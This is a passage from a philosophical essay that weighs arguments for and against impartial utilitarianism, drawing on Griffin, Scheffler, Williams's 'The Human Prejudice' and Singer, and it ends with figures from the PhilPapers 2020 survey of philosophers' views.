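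Even where Griffin is right, a utilitarian can accept his conclusion and keep her theory. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the best one open to a person, so it never requires an impossible act. Suppose Maria earns $60,000 and could never bring herself to give away more than $12,000. The best act open to her is then to give $12,000 wherever it would do the most good, counting every recipient equally. Her limits reduce what the theory requires of her, but they don't give her family's well-being any extra weight.

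What people can do also changes with time and circumstances. Someone who couldn't give up half her salary today might manage it in five years if she increased her donations gradually, or she might vote for a tax to raise money she would never give voluntarily. Griffin's argument is a good reason not to blame people for failing to do the impossible, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to become more impartial.

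### Whether valuing people already involves partiality

Samuel Scheffler's argument is more promising because it doesn't depend on weakness of will. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, he argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing oneself as having reasons that depend on it. If Nora said that she treasured her friendship with Ed but saw no more reason to visit him in hospital than to visit anyone else, we would doubt that she treasured it. The same is true of projects. A woman who values the novel she is writing sees a reason to finish it that doesn't apply to a stranger's novel.

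Scheffler concludes that creatures who value things in this way can hardly avoid some partiality. He thinks a morality that rejected all partiality would be "an incoherent enterprise", because it would conflict with our nature as beings with values.

He seems right about what it is to value a friend, but seeing oneself as having a reason isn't the same as having one. A man who values his family's honour may see himself as having a reason to avenge an insult, and most of us think he is mistaken. Street could say that Nora's values give her the reason, provided they survive reflection. A realist needs a further argument that friendship, unlike family honour, really provides reasons of the kind it seems to. A moral truth that few people could accept wholeheartedly would not be incoherent. Lange credits Shelly Kagan with the most forceful defence of the view that no partiality can be justified,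 and someone who holds that view could agree that morality is at odds with much of what we value.

Scheffler's argument also leaves open how strong the special reasons are. If Nora's friendship with Ed adds only a tenth to the weight of his needs, she still has a reason that depends on the friendship, but his gain of 5 units counts as 5.5, so she should sit with the stranger who would gain 8. Utilitarians who accept no such reasons must explain them away. Railton does this when he says that Juan should love Linda for her own sake because the world is better if he does. Juan would then see reasons that, according to the theory, don't help make his acts right. A person can live like that, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to understand her own life correctly.

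The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell adds that nobody could distribute love evenly. She is right, which is why no sensible utilitarian asks parents to love all children equally. But a mother can divide money and medicine however she likes without dividing her love.

### The human prejudice

Williams attacked the idea of an impartial standpoint most directly in *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that if the universe has no point of view, nothing can matter to it. People used to believe that human beings mattered to the universe, usually because they mattered to God. Williams thought that those who had given up this belief often made another mistake by concluding that we matter very little to the universe. Human beings matter to us, and he thought that was enough to explain why we treat them differently from other animals.

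Singer and others call favouring human beings speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, because "he's white" didn't sound like a reason. "It's a human being" does seem to work as a reason by itself. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how rational they are. Savulescu objected that racists could have simply favoured their own race without making excuses. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices actually work, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but racism would be no better if racists were more candid, so the contrast doesn't justify favouring human beings.

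Williams also criticized the ideal observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it on equally, much like the sympathetic spectator whom Rawls attacked. He thought that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that experience would destroy the planet if he could.

Singer replied in 2009, in a passage that Grau quotes, that this objection applies only to negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering and don't count happiness. If the world contained 100 units of suffering and 150 of happiness, a negative utilitarian would have reason to end it, but Singer would want it to continue. Grau defends Williams with a question from *The Brothers Karamazov*, whether one would agree to torture a single child to death to make humanity happy. He thinks that a sane, decent observer who felt all the world's pain might be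 too tormented for its pleasures to console him.

Singer has the stronger argument here. A health minister can compare two epidemics without feeling every death, and she would probably decide worse if she did. The observer's torment shows that nobody could bear to share everyone's pain, but it doesn't show that some people's pain matters less. The observer is still a poor foundation for ethics, because utilitarians have to decide what he is like before they can consult him. If he has no feelings, it is unclear why he would care about suffering. If he is compassionate, they must specify whether he is also loyal to anyone, which is the question they wanted him to settle.

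It is also doubtful that Williams's essay helps the mother. Loyalty to the human species gives her a reason to save a child before a hen, but that reason applies equally to every child. Such loyalty may even conflict with the usual defence of partiality, which holds that a shared history justifies special concern but a shared skin colour doesn't. Most people have no history with one another, so anyone who relies on this defence can't easily explain why belonging to the same species should count. The preference for humans may not be natural either, since young children hesitate more than adults between saving a person and saving a dog.

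Williams ended by imagining wise and benevolent aliens who want to rid us of our prejudices, or who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. A utilitarian might doubt their forecast, but would have to agree with them if it were correct. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Most people would side with humanity. But nationalists ask the same question, and Williams himself warned that appeals to group loyalty often come with violence and lies about outsiders.

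### Hostility is natural too

Human nature includes aggression as well as friendship and parental love. In *Ethics of self concern*, the philosopher John Cottingham quotes Hume's remark that we have "some particle of the dove" in us as well as elements of the wolf. Sinhababu observes that people who condemn genocide may be a minority in history, because so many societies have thought it right to slaughter their neighbours and take their land. If a moral theory had to fit everything that comes naturally to us, it would have to fit this willingness to slaughter too.

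The philosopher Mary Midgley wrote in *Beast and Man* that "we can and must reason from facts to values", and drew conclusions about the good life from what human beings want and need. Cottingham criticizes this step in *Neo naturalism and its pitfalls*. Facts about our needs matter to ethics. For example, anyone who cares about children should take into account that they need steady affection. But this argument works only because we already think it good for children to get what they need. We wouldn't draw the same kind of conclusion from a fact about what soldiers enjoy after a victory, even if it were just as well established.

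Partialists therefore need a way to keep parental love and reject hatred of outsiders. They could ask which feelings people would still have if they knew the facts. Much hostility depends on false beliefs, such as that their neighbours are stupid or plotting an attack, whereas a mother can love her son without believing that he is better than other children. This test doesn't assume that everyone counts equally, so partialists can use it without giving up their view. But it doesn't rule out the motives of a conqueror who has no false beliefs about his neighbours and wants their land.

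To condemn the conqueror or a racist gang, partialists have to judge natural feelings partly by how they affect outsiders. They then cannot object to utilitarianism merely because it requires people to resist a natural feeling, since they ask the conqueror to do the same. Concern for strangers is natural too. Williams himself said that we have reason to extend our sympathies to wider groups of people and to animals, and that humans are already disposed to do so.

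### What philosophers believe

The most recent PhilPapers survey, in 2020, asked professional philosophers about several of these questions. The table gives the wording and percentages from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. People could endorse more than one answer, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Question | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| **Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?** | deontology 32.05%, consequentialism 30.56%, virtue ethics 36.99% |
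| **Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?** | moral realism 62.07%, moral anti-realism 26.12% |
| **Moral judgment: cognitivism or non-cognitivism?** | cognitivism 69.25%, non-cognitivism 20.72% |
| **Morality: non-naturalism, naturalist realism, constructivism, expressivism, or error theory?** | non-naturalism 26.56%, naturalist realism 31.64%, constructivism 20.80%, expressivism 10.64%, error theory 5.27% |
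| **Ought implies can: yes or no?** | yes 62.86%, no 28.29% |
| **Practical reason: Aristotelian, Humean, or Kantian?** | Aristotelian 38.74%, Humean 30.63%, Kantian 18.92% |

Virtue ethicists explain right action by what a person of good character would do. Cognitivists think moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Naturalist realists, such as Sinhababu, think moral truths are part of the world that science studies, while non-naturalists think they are truths of another kind. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that there are no such facts.

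Most PhilPapers respondents were realists, so they would probably agree that a theory can be unnatural and still be true. But they disagreed about which theory is true. When PhilPapers counted only people who endorsed a single answer on normative ethics, 19.70% chose deontology, 21.42% consequentialism and 25.04% virtue ethics.

None of these questions was about universal utilitarianism, and many consequentialists, including Hooker, reject it. In the same survey, 532 respondents leaned towards consequentialism but only 382 leaned towards pushing the man in the footbridge case, so at least 150 of the 532 didn't favour pushing. Williams might have objected to choosing a theory at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory to capture.

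In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that 23% of the philosophers they invited (1,785 of 7,685) completed their survey. Outside six English-speaking countries, they invited only people who published in English. Those who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that the results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

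If exactly one of the three theories of normative ethics were true, at least 63% of the respondents would have failed to endorse it, which is a poor basis for deferring to them as experts. Lewis Ross, whose abstract appears in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), calls philosophers notoriously sceptical about deferring to one another's work. A larger majority wouldn't settle the matter either, because most philosophers could be wrong if realists are right, and if Street is right, what the mother has reason to do depends on her own values, which she can't discover by counting other people's.
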